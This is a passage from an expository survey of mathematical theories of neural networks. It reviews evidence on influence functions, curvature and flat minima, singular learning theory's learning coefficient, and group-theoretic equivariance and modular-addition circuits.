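The usual test removes random subsets of the training data and retrains the model on the remainder. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

Hong and colleagues retrained each design of a small network that classified handwritten digits about 5,000 times. The exact Hessian generally scored best, followed by the Fisher matrix, the Fisher matrix without interactions between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. More exact calculations thus generally worked better, as the theory implies, whereas Benzing had found that K-FAC beat the exact calculation in optimisers.

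Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix caused 72 per cent of the total drop in score between the exact Hessian and K-FAC after 10 passes through the data, but only 5 per cent after 1,000 passes. This matters for language models because developers seldom train them until the loss stops falling.

EK-FAC did poorly on larger networks in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which compared it with a new method of the same name. MAGIC differentiates the final loss back through every step of training rather than using a curvature matrix. This gives the exact effect of a tiny change in a training example's weight. In tests that removed random sets of 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs, MAGIC scored 0.96, while EK-FAC and TRAK, another approximate method, reached at most about 0.25. On a fine-tuned language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than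 chance. The test favours MAGIC somewhat, because it fixes all random choices in training, whereas the older methods are designed to predict an average over many runs. MAGIC also takes three to five times as much computation for each query as training the model.

MAGIC also doesn't work for long runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, MAGIC's numbers grew until 45 per cent of the scores overflowed, and a version that limited their growth scored only about 0.2. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, MAGIC scored 0.86 to 0.99. But its rankings of individual blocks of text were almost uncorrelated between runs with different random seeds (the correlation was below 0.09), although the kinds of text that mattered most were the same. So it may only be possible to say which document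 a model learned something from for one particular run.

### Comparison with word matching

BM25 is a search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. It takes little computation and doesn't use the model, which makes it a demanding baseline. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents for a billion-parameter model and found that EK-FAC and BM25 shared 11 of their top 100. Two random rankings would share 0.1 on average, and influence scores computed without curvature shared about one with BM25. They did not retrain the model, so the overlap doesn't show which ranking is right where EK-FAC and BM25 differ.

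Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods by retraining in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They chose 50 facts that a small language model had learned from 1.56 million short examples, of which 11,522 stated one of these facts. For each method, they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy on the 50 facts fell from the original average of 86 per cent. They also tried each gradient method with a loss based on log-odds. The usual loss gives almost no gradient for a word that the model already predicts confidently, so a well-learned source gets a low score. The log-odds loss removes this effect.

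| Examples removed | Fall in accuracy, usual loss (points) | Fall in accuracy, log-odds (points) | Fact-stating examples removed, usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 17% |
| Gradients without curvature | 7 | 22 | 8% |
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | 13% |
| BM25 | 15 | – | 76% |
| All that state the facts | 9 | – | 100% |

The first two rows differ only in the curvature matrix, which more than quadruples the fall with the usual loss and doubles it with log-odds. In the last row, deleting every statement of the facts did surprisingly little harm, so the model must have been able to infer most of the answers from other examples. BM25 is better than EK-FAC at finding statements of a fact, but worse at finding the examples the model depends on. Part of EK-FAC's effect is indiscriminate, because removing the examples it selected also lowered the score on other facts of the same kind by 11 points,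 compared with 2 points for BM25.

In another test, Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts, so they knew every true source. BM25 found nearly all of the sources. EK-FAC found 59 per cent of those for invented functions, but 6 per cent once the data included decoys worded like the query. With log-odds and only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document, EK-FAC found them all, but gradients without curvature came within a percentage point of that result. Curvature still helped on a harder task with invented sorting rules, where EK-FAC found 55 per cent of the sources and gradients without curvature found 31 per cent.

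Sindlinger and colleagues studied grammar as well as facts. They removed every sentence with a certain construction from the training data, trained a second model to confirm that the ability disappeared, and then checked whether influence scores for the first model ranked those sentences highly. K-FAC did best of three influence methods on all four constructions, and plain gradients did worst. The share of K-FAC's ten top-ranked sentences that contained the construction ranged from 86 per cent, for sentences such as "There are few cars", to 30 per cent, for reflexives such as "himself". BM25 scored 100 per cent on reflexives, presumably by matching the word. Many of K-FAC's apparent misses were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The eigenvalue correction made no clear difference, unlike on digits.

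Influence functions reach the grade of prediction. Correcting gradients for curvature usually identifies influential data better than using plain gradients, and in one retraining test it also beat word matching. But the accuracy is modest, and information geometry deserves only part of the credit, because the formula comes from robust statistics and uses the Hessian, for which the Fisher matrix is a practical substitute.

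### Flat minima and rescaled weights

Curvature also features in a popular explanation of why networks generalise. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a network generalises better if training ends in a flat region of the loss landscape than in a narrow valley. New data shift the landscape slightly, which raises the loss at a fixed point steeply in a narrow valley but barely changes it in a flat region. A later paper by Nitish Keskar and others made the idea widely known by reporting that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse generalisation.

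In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues found a serious flaw in using curvature to predict generalisation. Multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10. Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this exactly, so the network computes the same function, but the curvature of the loss changes. For example, a network with two weights might output $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$ and be trained to output 1 when x = 1. If the loss is half the squared error, any positive weights whose product is 1 fit perfectly, and the largest curvature at such a point is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. This is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1). The curvature is about 50 times as large for the second network, but both networks give the same output for every input, so they must generalise equally well.

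Flatness in the raw weights therefore can't be the reason a function generalises. Flatness could still correlate with generalisation among ordinarily trained networks, since training may rarely produce such lopsided weights.

Information geometry may help repair the claim because it measures distance between predictions, but the Fisher matrix alone isn't enough. In the example it equals the Hessian, so its entries also change under rescaling. A quantity that stays fixed has to combine the matrix with something that changes in the opposite way. Tengyuan Liang and others proposed one candidate, the Fisher–Rao norm $\theta^\top F \theta$, which is 4 for both networks above.

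This norm turns out to contain little about the landscape. In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by 1 + ε multiplies the output by $(1+\varepsilon)^L$. With the squared error, it follows that

$$\theta^\top F \theta = L^2\, \mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]$$

So anyone who knows the number of layers can calculate the norm from the size of the outputs, without looking at a single weight.

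Experiments have not established the general claim. Cheongjae Jang and colleagues (2022) defined a sharpness measure that compares changes in the loss with changes in the predicted distribution, so it does not depend on how one writes the weights. Penalising it during training improved their networks' performance, which supports its use as a training aid. In a broader study of modern networks, Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) tested measures that are unaffected by rescaling the weights but are not based on the Fisher matrix. Sharpness correlated more strongly with settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation, and in several cases the sharper networks did better on data unlike their training data. The learning rate had similarly confounded results on persistent homology dimension.

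A Fisher-based measure may also give little information beyond the training loss. *Loss-Parameterized Fisher Width Along Learning Trajectories* (Ky, 2026) tracked one such measure in a classifier with 30 weights, trained with gradient descent and three other optimisers. At equal loss, the measure's values for the other three were on average within 1 per cent of those for gradient descent. In a network with two hidden layers, the values for Adam differed clearly from those for gradient descent, so there the measure did give information that the loss did not. Ky's measure is not invariant under rescaling either.

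Dinh's counterexample is the firmest result on this subject, and it needs only school algebra. The Fisher-based measures are descriptions: they remove the dependence on arbitrary choices, but nobody has shown that they predict generalisation reliably where simpler quantities fail. (The learning coefficient of singular learning theory is another measure of flatness that does not depend on the choice of parameters.)

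### One path for many networks

The training of two different networks is easier to compare through their predictions than through their weights, because a weight in one has no counterpart in the other. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), by Jialin Mao and others, represents each network, at each stage of training, by the probabilities it assigns to every class for every image. With N images and C classes, these probabilities define a point in a space of N(C − 1) dimensions, or 450,000 for the 50,000 training images and ten classes of CIFAR-10. The networks differed in architecture, size, optimiser, regularisation, data augmentation and starting weights.

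An ordinary measure of overlap between distributions fails in so many dimensions. If two networks' predictions overlap by 99 per cent on each image, the overlap for all 50,000 images together is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50,000 times, or about 10⁻²¹⁸. Nearly every pair of networks would look completely different. The study therefore took the logarithm and averaged over images:

$$d(p, q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sqrt{p_n(c)\, q_n(c)}$$

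The same two networks are now 0.01 apart. For tiny changes in the weights, this distance is proportional to the one given by the Fisher matrix. A method similar to PCA showed that the points from all the networks lay close to one surface with only a few effective dimensions. Architecture visibly affected the path, while the other choices had little effect. Larger networks followed much the same path as smaller ones, but faster.

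Some of this similarity is unavoidable. An untrained classifier usually spreads its probabilities fairly evenly, and a fully trained one gives nearly all the probability to the correct label, so most paths start and end at similar predictions. But Mao and colleagues also started networks from very different predictions, and these networks still approached the solution along a similar surface.

The geometry supplied a distance that works across architectures, but it did not explain why the surface has so few dimensions. A follow-up, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), attributes this to the task. It found similar paths in linear networks, where the mathematics is tractable. In the simplest linear model, gradient descent reduces the error along each principal direction of the inputs at a rate proportional to their variance in that direction. If the variances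 are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, then when the first error has shrunk to 0.005 per cent of its original size, the second is still at 37 per cent and the third at 90 per cent. When variances fall off this steeply, as they do for photographs, the network changes much along only a few directions during training.

The finding that networks share a surface is surprising but descriptive. It would become predictive if someone used the early part of a new network's path to forecast the rest better than by extrapolating its loss curve. Plain PCA of the predicted probabilities would be a sensible baseline for the distance, since it might show the surface just as clearly without information geometry.

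### Information passing through the layers

Fisher information can also be about a quantity in the outside world rather than the network's weights. In *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to estimate the horizontal position of a small figure from camera images so dark that the noise was stronger than the signal. The Fisher information I in the images measures how strongly their distribution depends on the position. By a classical theorem, no unbiased estimate of the position can have a variance below 1/I, and no layer can recover information that the previous layer has lost.

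Estimating I directly from images with many pixels is infeasible, so the team used a lower bound that needs only the mean image μ and the covariance Σ of the noise:

$$J = \left(\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1}\, \frac{\partial \mu}{\partial \theta}$$

Here θ is the position. Passing the data through random nonlinear functions first tightened the bound. At its best, the network carried nearly all the information from input to output and came close to the theoretical limit. Further training lost information through overfitting, so a user can watch for this loss to decide when to stop, without a validation set.

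Neural persistence was meant to provide the same saving, but this method has a clearer rationale. The Fisher information also shows how much improvement was possible, whereas a flat validation curve shows only that the network has stopped improving. In this one experiment, this limit on improvement can be calculated before training begins, so it is a prediction. The method needs many noisy measurements at known values of a continuous quantity. Laboratories can often collect these, but most language tasks do not have them.

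## Singular learning theory and degenerate parameters

Singular learning theory also measures how flat the loss is around a trained network, but rescaling the weights does not change its measure. Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for Bayesian statistics, in which learning produces a probability distribution over all possible weights. Its main tools come from algebraic geometry, the study of the shapes that polynomial equations define. A group of researchers has recently used it to follow how structure forms inside networks during training, an approach called developmental interpretability.

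### Redundant parameters

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, gives a separate setting with the same output. The weights can also change continuously without affecting the output, either by rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights, as in Dinh's counterexample on flat minima, or by varying the incoming weights of a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero.

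Predictions do not change along such a path, so the Fisher information matrix is zero in that direction. Suppose a model predicts abx plus random noise of variance 1, with weights a = b = 1 and inputs whose average square is 1. Its Fisher matrix is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Raising a and lowering b by the same tiny amount barely changes their product, so the matrix sends (1, −1) to zero. It therefore has determinant 0 and no inverse.

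Classical statistics assumes that this never happens. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is invertible everywhere, and singular otherwise. In a regular model with d parameters, the loss around the best setting is shaped like a bowl, and a Bayesian comparison of models charges for complexity as follows:

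$$\frac{d}{2}\log n + \frac{1}{2}\log\det H$$

Here n is the number of examples and H is the Hessian of the loss. In a singular model, det H can be 0, and its logarithm is then minus infinity. The first term also fails, because with a million examples it adds 6.9 for every parameter, including those that have no effect.

### The free-energy formula

The free energy of a region of parameter space measures how much probability the region receives once the data are in:

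$$F_n = -\log \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

$L_n$ is the average loss on the n examples and φ is the prior, the distribution over weights before any data. A lower free energy means a higher probability. For a region around a minimum w*, Watanabe's formula gives

$$F_n = nL_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O(1)$$

The learning coefficient λ takes the place of d/2. It describes how quickly the volume V(ε) of parameters whose loss lies within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε falls:

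$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$$

The multiplicity m is a whole number, usually a minor correction.

In one dimension, volume means length. The loss w² is below ε when w lies between −ε^{1/2} and ε^{1/2}, an interval of length 2ε^{1/2}, so λ = 1/2. The loss w⁴ is below ε on an interval of length 2ε^{1/4}, so λ = 1/4. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. Lau and colleagues interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error: half a bit for w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴.

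The contributions of independent directions to λ add up. If the loss curves like w² in all d directions, λ is d/2, as in the classical formula. A direction with no effect on the loss contributes nothing. The model abx with loss (ab − 1)² has two weights, but its λ is 1/2 because the loss depends only on their product.

The curvature affects the constant c but not the exponent, so 100w² has the same λ as w². Lau and colleagues prove more generally that no smooth, invertible change of parameters alters λ. The two networks in Dinh's counterexample therefore have the same λ, despite their very different curvatures.

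The formula describes a trade-off between fit and complexity. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a λ that is 10 higher. With 1,000 examples, the loss term favors the more accurate solution by 10 and the complexity term favors the simpler one by 69, so the simpler solution is more probable. With 10,000 examples, the figures are 100 and 92, so the more accurate solution is more probable. A Bayesian learner can therefore switch abruptly from one kind of solution to another as data accumulate. Researchers hope that similar switches explain the sudden changes they see during training, although a training step is not the same as an additional example.

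### Estimating the coefficient

Calculating λ exactly requires algebra that is intractable for real networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), for example, concerns models with two parameters. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate λ by sampling. They start at the trained weights w* and repeatedly take a small step down the gradient of the loss on a batch of data, add random noise, and pull the weights slightly back towards w*. After discarding the early steps, they average the loss over the rest and compute

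$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\big(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

The estimate is low if small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. In the one-dimensional examples, ideal sampling without the pull towards w* gives exactly 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

The main test uses deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Such a network computes only what a single matrix could, but its many layers make the parameters highly redundant. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for its learning coefficient, and the estimates of Lau and colleagues closely followed the formula on networks with up to 100 million parameters. However, the formula gives the smallest λ among the best parameter settings, while Lau and colleagues estimated λ at randomly chosen ones, where the true value could be higher.

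*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) repeated the test at points where the exact local value was known. The standard sampler was accurate at typical points but consistently underestimated the value at the most degenerate ones. At step sizes where its average error at the degenerate points was near zero, many runs diverged. A version that adapts the step size to each weight, as Adam does, worked over a wider range of settings but overestimated the value at typical points. Existing convergence theorems do not explain any of this success, because their assumptions are false for deep linear networks. In a small language model, where the true value is unknown, the standard sampler sometimes returned plausible but wrong estimates without obvious warning.

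### A known mechanism in a language model

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether such measurements agree with a mechanism they had found by other means. They used Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters and 154 saved versions from its training. The model's task was to predict the closing bracket that matches the most recent unmatched opening bracket. By removing and altering parts of the network, they identified 26 of its 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks that perform this task. Deleting the information about open brackets from the parts that write it lowered accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent.

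They then varied the weights of one part at a time, keeping the changes so small that the model's predictions were preserved. In this region the loss was almost purely quadratic, and the estimate of λ depended only on the curvatures $\mu_i$, the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix:

$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{s\mu_i}{1 + s\mu_i}$$

The number s depends on the sampler's settings. If s is 1,000, a direction with curvature 1 adds almost 0.5 to the estimate, one with curvature 0.001 adds 0.25, and one with curvature 0.000001 adds almost nothing. The estimate therefore roughly counts the directions that the data constrain. It equals half the "effective number of parameters" that David MacKay defined in 1992 without using singular learning theory. The next term in the expansion, which would reveal directions that behave like w⁴, typically changed the estimate by only 0.03 per cent.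 The estimate also kept growing as s increased, so it did not give a single value of λ.

The table shows how well three quantities tracked changes in a part's importance between successive versions of the model. Ji and colleagues measured importance by removing the part and recording how much the predictions changed. The figures are median rank correlations, corrected for loss, weight size and training step. The last column uses the median importance of all parts instead of each part's own, to show how much of the correlation comes from a trend common to the whole model.

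| Quantity | Part's own importance | Median importance |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature (Fisher trace) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the part's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature mostly followed the common trend. Sensitivity to scaling did far better than the other two, as expected, since shrinking a part's output slightly is a mild form of removing it. The count, which is closest to the learning coefficient, was specific to each part, but its correlation was only 0.09 for the 26 parts of the known mechanism. Ji and colleagues explain that these parts became more important by having a larger effect along directions that the data already constrained, which a count does not measure.

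Their results also cast doubt on earlier estimates for large models. With standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer measuring the neighbourhood of the trained network. When the pull back towards the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected only the pull. The estimates made with standard settings were still somewhat informative, because they tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the latest unmatched bracket, which no local measure did. The study covers one model and one artificial task. On ordinary text with brackets, the correlation between a local estimate of λ and importance at the end of training was 0.16, against 0.64 on the artificial strings.

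### Compression

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, studied whole Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Their theorem is about transmitting data by first sending a model and then the data encoded with it. For n examples, the message is about λ log n longer than with the best possible code. A solution that occupies more volume can be specified with less precision, so it adds less length. With a million examples, specifying a weight takes about 10 bits if the loss behaves like w² and about 5 bits if it behaves like w⁴.

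To test the connection, Urdshals and colleagues compressed the models, for instance by storing each weight with fewer bits, until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. Models with a higher estimated λ tended to be less compressible. When the weights were rounded, the relationship was linear over much of training. They regard this as an independent check on the estimates, since nobody knows the true λ of a large language model.

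The two measurements are not very independent, however. Rounding changes all the weights a little, and the sampler does the same with random noise, so both measure how quickly the loss rises when the weights change. Someone who wants to know how far a model can be compressed can compress it without choosing any sampler settings. Urdshals and colleagues also argue that degeneracy matters more for compression than curvature does. This is true in the limit of a tiny permitted loss, but Ji and colleagues found that curvature explained nearly the whole estimate at the scales they could measure.

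### Stages and attention heads

The best-known application of the theory follows the estimated λ through the training of small language models. Jesse Hoogland and others used these estimates to divide training into five stages, which *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes. The model first learns common pairs of tokens and then longer patterns. In the third stage, some attention heads start attending to the previous token. In the fourth, the model forms induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" occurred earlier in a text, they help predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Nobody determined what mainly changes in the fifth stage.

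The descriptions of these stages come from other measurements, such as how well the model predicts pairs of tokens and where its heads attend. Those measurements could have revealed the first four stages without an estimate of λ. The potential advantage of λ is that researchers can estimate it without knowing in advance what to look for. The fifth stage would be the best evidence of this if someone found out what the model learns in it.

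A refined version varies the weights of one attention head while holding the rest fixed. According to Ji and colleagues, George Wang and others used it to distinguish the roles of heads in models whose mechanisms were already known. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) cites the same work as a study of how heads specialise during training. When the task is already known, sensitivity to scaling is an obvious baseline, since it tracked a head's importance much better in the Pythia-1B study and needs no sampling.

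*Patterning* (2026) intervenes in training instead of only observing it. It uses susceptibilities, related quantities that connect the training data to a network's internal structure, to decide which examples should count for more. Changing how much each example counted sped up or delayed the formation of the induction heads. A useful control would be to give more weight to texts with many repeated phrases, which induction heads plainly need. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies the approach to reward models, which score the answers of language models, to try to remove their biases.

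Lau and colleagues also measured λ in ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. A higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum each led to a lower λ and higher test accuracy, even when the training loss had fallen to zero. So λ contained information that the training loss did not. But the learning rate, batch size and momentum, which are known before training, predicted the accuracy equally well in this experiment. Lau and colleagues report no control for the learning rate, which had confounded similar results for persistent homology dimension.

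### Does the theory explain generalisation?

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain why networks generalise. With enough data, the posterior favours solutions with a low λ. To conclude that these work well on new inputs, one must also assume that a low λ means a simple function. Skalse argues that this depends entirely on how the parameters determine the function, and offers a polynomial with 15 parameters as a counterexample:

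$$f(x) = \theta_1 + \theta_2\theta_3 x + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6 x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10} x^3 + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15} x^4$$

Fitting this model to a single data point is supposed to favor a complicated solution such as x⁴, because more parameters can vary at that solution without changing the function.

The example does not work as stated. With enough data to fix all five coefficients, each contributes 1/2 to λ whether or not it is zero, so every polynomial in the family has λ = 5/2. With one data point, λ is 1/2 everywhere, because $\theta_1$ alone can always correct the fit. But the general argument survives, and Lau and colleagues supply an example that does work. Their model has one weight w between 0 and 1, and mixes a simple function $f_1$ with a random lookup table $f_2$:

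$$f(x, w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1 - w^8) f_2(x)$$

Near w = 1, the squared error grows like (1 − w)², so the simple function has λ = 1/2. Near w = 0, it grows like w¹⁶, so the lookup table has λ = 1/16. The model favours the lookup table because its λ is lower. The paper acknowledges that a preference for low λ cannot by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions, but suggests that low λ and simple functions may be connected in real networks.

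In the discussion of Skalse's post, Daniel Murfet, who helped develop the estimator, separated two questions. One is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, which Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering. The other is why neural networks in particular generalise on real data, which Murfet agreed the theory does not answer. Skalse said this described the criticism exactly. Murfet saw the theory's present value in the study of sudden transitions and emerging structure, and Skalse agreed that it could help there. FAR.AI's summary of a 2025 talk by Hoogland, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, still credits the theory with explaining why neural networks generalise.

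Patrick Forré of the University of Amsterdam objected that the theory does make a prediction about generalisation. For large n, the expected error of a Bayesian learner on new data, beyond the unavoidable part, is about λ/n. With λ = 50 and 10,000 examples, that is 0.005. This result leaves open why λ should be small for networks trained on photographs or text. Another participant suggested that if a network with four hidden neurons learns data that three neurons could have generated, the spare neuron gives the weights extra freedom and lowers λ. Simple data would then lead to a low λ, provided that "simple" means a small network could have generated it. Skalse replied that this assumes that networks' biases match the world, which is what needs explaining.

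Skalse prefers a more direct account, in which a network with random weights is exponentially more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, and training resembles drawing random weights until they fit the data. This account needs no algebraic geometry, but it does not yet explain why neural networks are more strongly biased toward simple functions than polynomials are.

A separate problem is that the theory relies on unlimited data. Skalse points out that classical theory already guarantees good generalisation in that limit. Dmitry Vaintrob, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, adds that with finite data the formula's errors may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Murfet considers this an empirical question and reports that the formula worked surprisingly well in small models with little data. However, Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B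 the number of constrained directions was still rising at the finest scale they examined.

Critics also often object that networks learn by gradient descent, not by Bayesian updating. Skalse rejects this objection because experiments suggest that the two give similar results, while Murfet considers the gap larger. Another participant pointed to networks trained on modular addition, which sometimes memorise the answers even though a general solution exists. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the role of λ in choosing between solutions has a rigorous basis only for Bayesian learning, and *Patterning* assumes that gradient descent finds what the Bayesian posterior favours. One could test this assumption by training many networks on a task with several known solutions of equal loss and checking whether λ or the overall size of the weights better predicts which solution they reach.

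## Symmetry groups and infinite-width limits as comparison cases

Two other areas of mathematics have produced firmer results on neural networks than most of the work described so far. Group theory, the study of symmetry, gave engineers a systematic way to design layers and helped researchers work out how some very small networks do arithmetic. The study of infinitely wide networks led to a rule for setting learning rates that developers have used to train large language models.

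### Layers that respect a symmetry

A group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine into another and each can be undone. Rotations form a group, but The Gradient's article points out that shrinking photographs does not, because many photographs shrink to the same small picture.

A layer is equivariant, as in the categorical account, if transforming its input transforms its output in the same way. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change. For example, a network that detects whether a photograph contains a cat should give the same output wherever the cat is.

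On a row of pixels that wraps round at the ends, a layer that subtracts from each pixel its left-hand neighbour is equivariant to shifts. With four pixels, the input (0, 0, 5, 0) gives the output (0, 0, 5, −5). Shifting the input one place to the right, to (0, 0, 0, 5), gives (−5, 0, 0, 5), which is the old output shifted one place to the right. A layer that doubles only the third pixel is not equivariant, because it turns the 5 into a 10 in the third position but leaves it unchanged in the fourth.

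Representation theory makes it possible to list every linear layer that passes this test. The method is to write each transformation as a matrix and split the space of inputs into the smallest parts that the transformations never mix, called irreducible representations. For shifts of a row of pixels, these parts are the waves of the discrete Fourier transform. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, so an equivariant linear layer can change each wave's size and phase but not its frequency. With 1,000 pixels, this leaves 1,000 free numbers instead of a million, and the permitted layers are exactly the convolutions.

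The same method works for groups where the answer is harder to guess. When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same but the force on each atom rotates with it. A linear layer that takes two three-dimensional vectors per atom and outputs one has 18 weights if unrestricted. Equivariance to rotation leaves only two, because the output must be a weighted sum of the two input vectors. An equivariant linear layer that maps a vector to an energy can only output zero, because a half turn can reverse the vector, and so the sign of the output, but must leave the energy unchanged. Designers therefore add nonlinear steps, such as taking a vector's length.

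### Built-in symmetry against more data

Convolutional networks were developed more than 40 years ago without this theory, so their success is only weak evidence for it. Results on molecules are better evidence. In 2022 Simon Batzner and others reported that NequIP, an equivariant network that predicts the forces between atoms, outperformed existing models with up to a thousand times less training data. This is a practical gain because the training data come from quantum-mechanical calculations that take a lot of computing time. But NequIP also differed from those models in other ways, so equivariance may not account for all of the improvement.

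The alternative is data augmentation, training an ordinary network on shifted or rotated copies of the data until it learns the symmetry. The Gradient's author believes this is still the most common approach, but once expected it to work only for simple symmetries and was surprised by AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. Its predecessor had rotational symmetry built into the part that positions the atoms, but AlphaFold 3 uses a non-equivariant design and learns from randomly rotated examples. This shows that a leading system can do without the constraint, though it isn't a controlled test because so much else changed between the two versions.

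The Gradient's author suggests that the outcome depends on how complex the symmetry is relative to the amount of training data, and expects other designs to replace equivariant ones as datasets grow. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), by Johann Brehmer and others, supports only part of this. It compared equivariant and ordinary transformers trained to predict the motion of interacting rigid bodies. The equivariant networks learned more from the same data, though the ordinary ones could close this gap with data augmentation and enough passes through the data. But the equivariant networks did better at every computing budget tested. The study covered a single simulated problem, and a design that uses computation well in a benchmark may still be slow or awkward to run on the hardware a company has.

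### Fourier components in modular addition

Group theory has also helped to explain networks that nobody designed to be symmetric. In 2023 Neel Nanda and others worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. The network stores the sine and cosine of each number's angle and can combine them with a formula from school trigonometry:

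$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer scores 1, but on a clock with 59 positions, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.994. The network therefore uses several frequencies to separate the two more clearly. At frequency 10, where each step of one moves the hand ten places, the same wrong answer scores only 0.48.

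Nanda's team tested this account by removing frequencies from the network. Performance collapsed when they removed the few that the network relied on, but removing the others did no harm and even helped slightly. They also used the account to track grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later gives correct answers to new ones. The useful frequencies grew gradually, well before the network suddenly improved on new examples.

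The waves in this explanation are the irreducible representations of the shifts of a clock, the same ones that determine the permitted convolutions. Bilal Chughtai and others proposed that networks learn to combine the elements of any group through its irreducible representations. Dashiell Stander and others studied networks that learned to combine permutations and described a different algorithm, based on cosets. For example, among the orderings of five cards, all those with the ace in third place form one coset. Wilson Wu and others combined parts of both accounts and put the result to an unusually strict test, using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. They could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks trained on permutations of five objects, but got no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

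A similar dispute arose over ordinary modular addition. Ziqian Zhong and others reported in 2023 that some networks use the clock algorithm above, while others use a "pizza" algorithm that simply adds the two points on the circle:

$$\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b = 2\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\,\cos\frac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}$$

The sum still contains the angle needed for the answer, but its size now depends on how far apart the two numbers are, and shrinks to zero if they are on opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and others treated this dependence as the distinguishing feature of a pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the homology of the two designs and found nearly identical shapes. They also found the dependence in supposed clock networks, including one downloaded from the 2023 study.

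They then trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. In both designs, these pairs clustered around a = b, as expected if the networks add the two points. The remaining difference between the designs was small but statistically significant. Earlier in 2025, several members of the team had argued that all these networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers.

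Researchers agree that the networks use Fourier components but disagree about how the networks combine them. Removing a frequency can't show whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm, since both need it. The explanation has succeeded on a task that is itself a group operation, so group theory was bound to be relevant. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that larger networks will need explanations that cover other kinds of task.

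### Why the best learning rate changes with width

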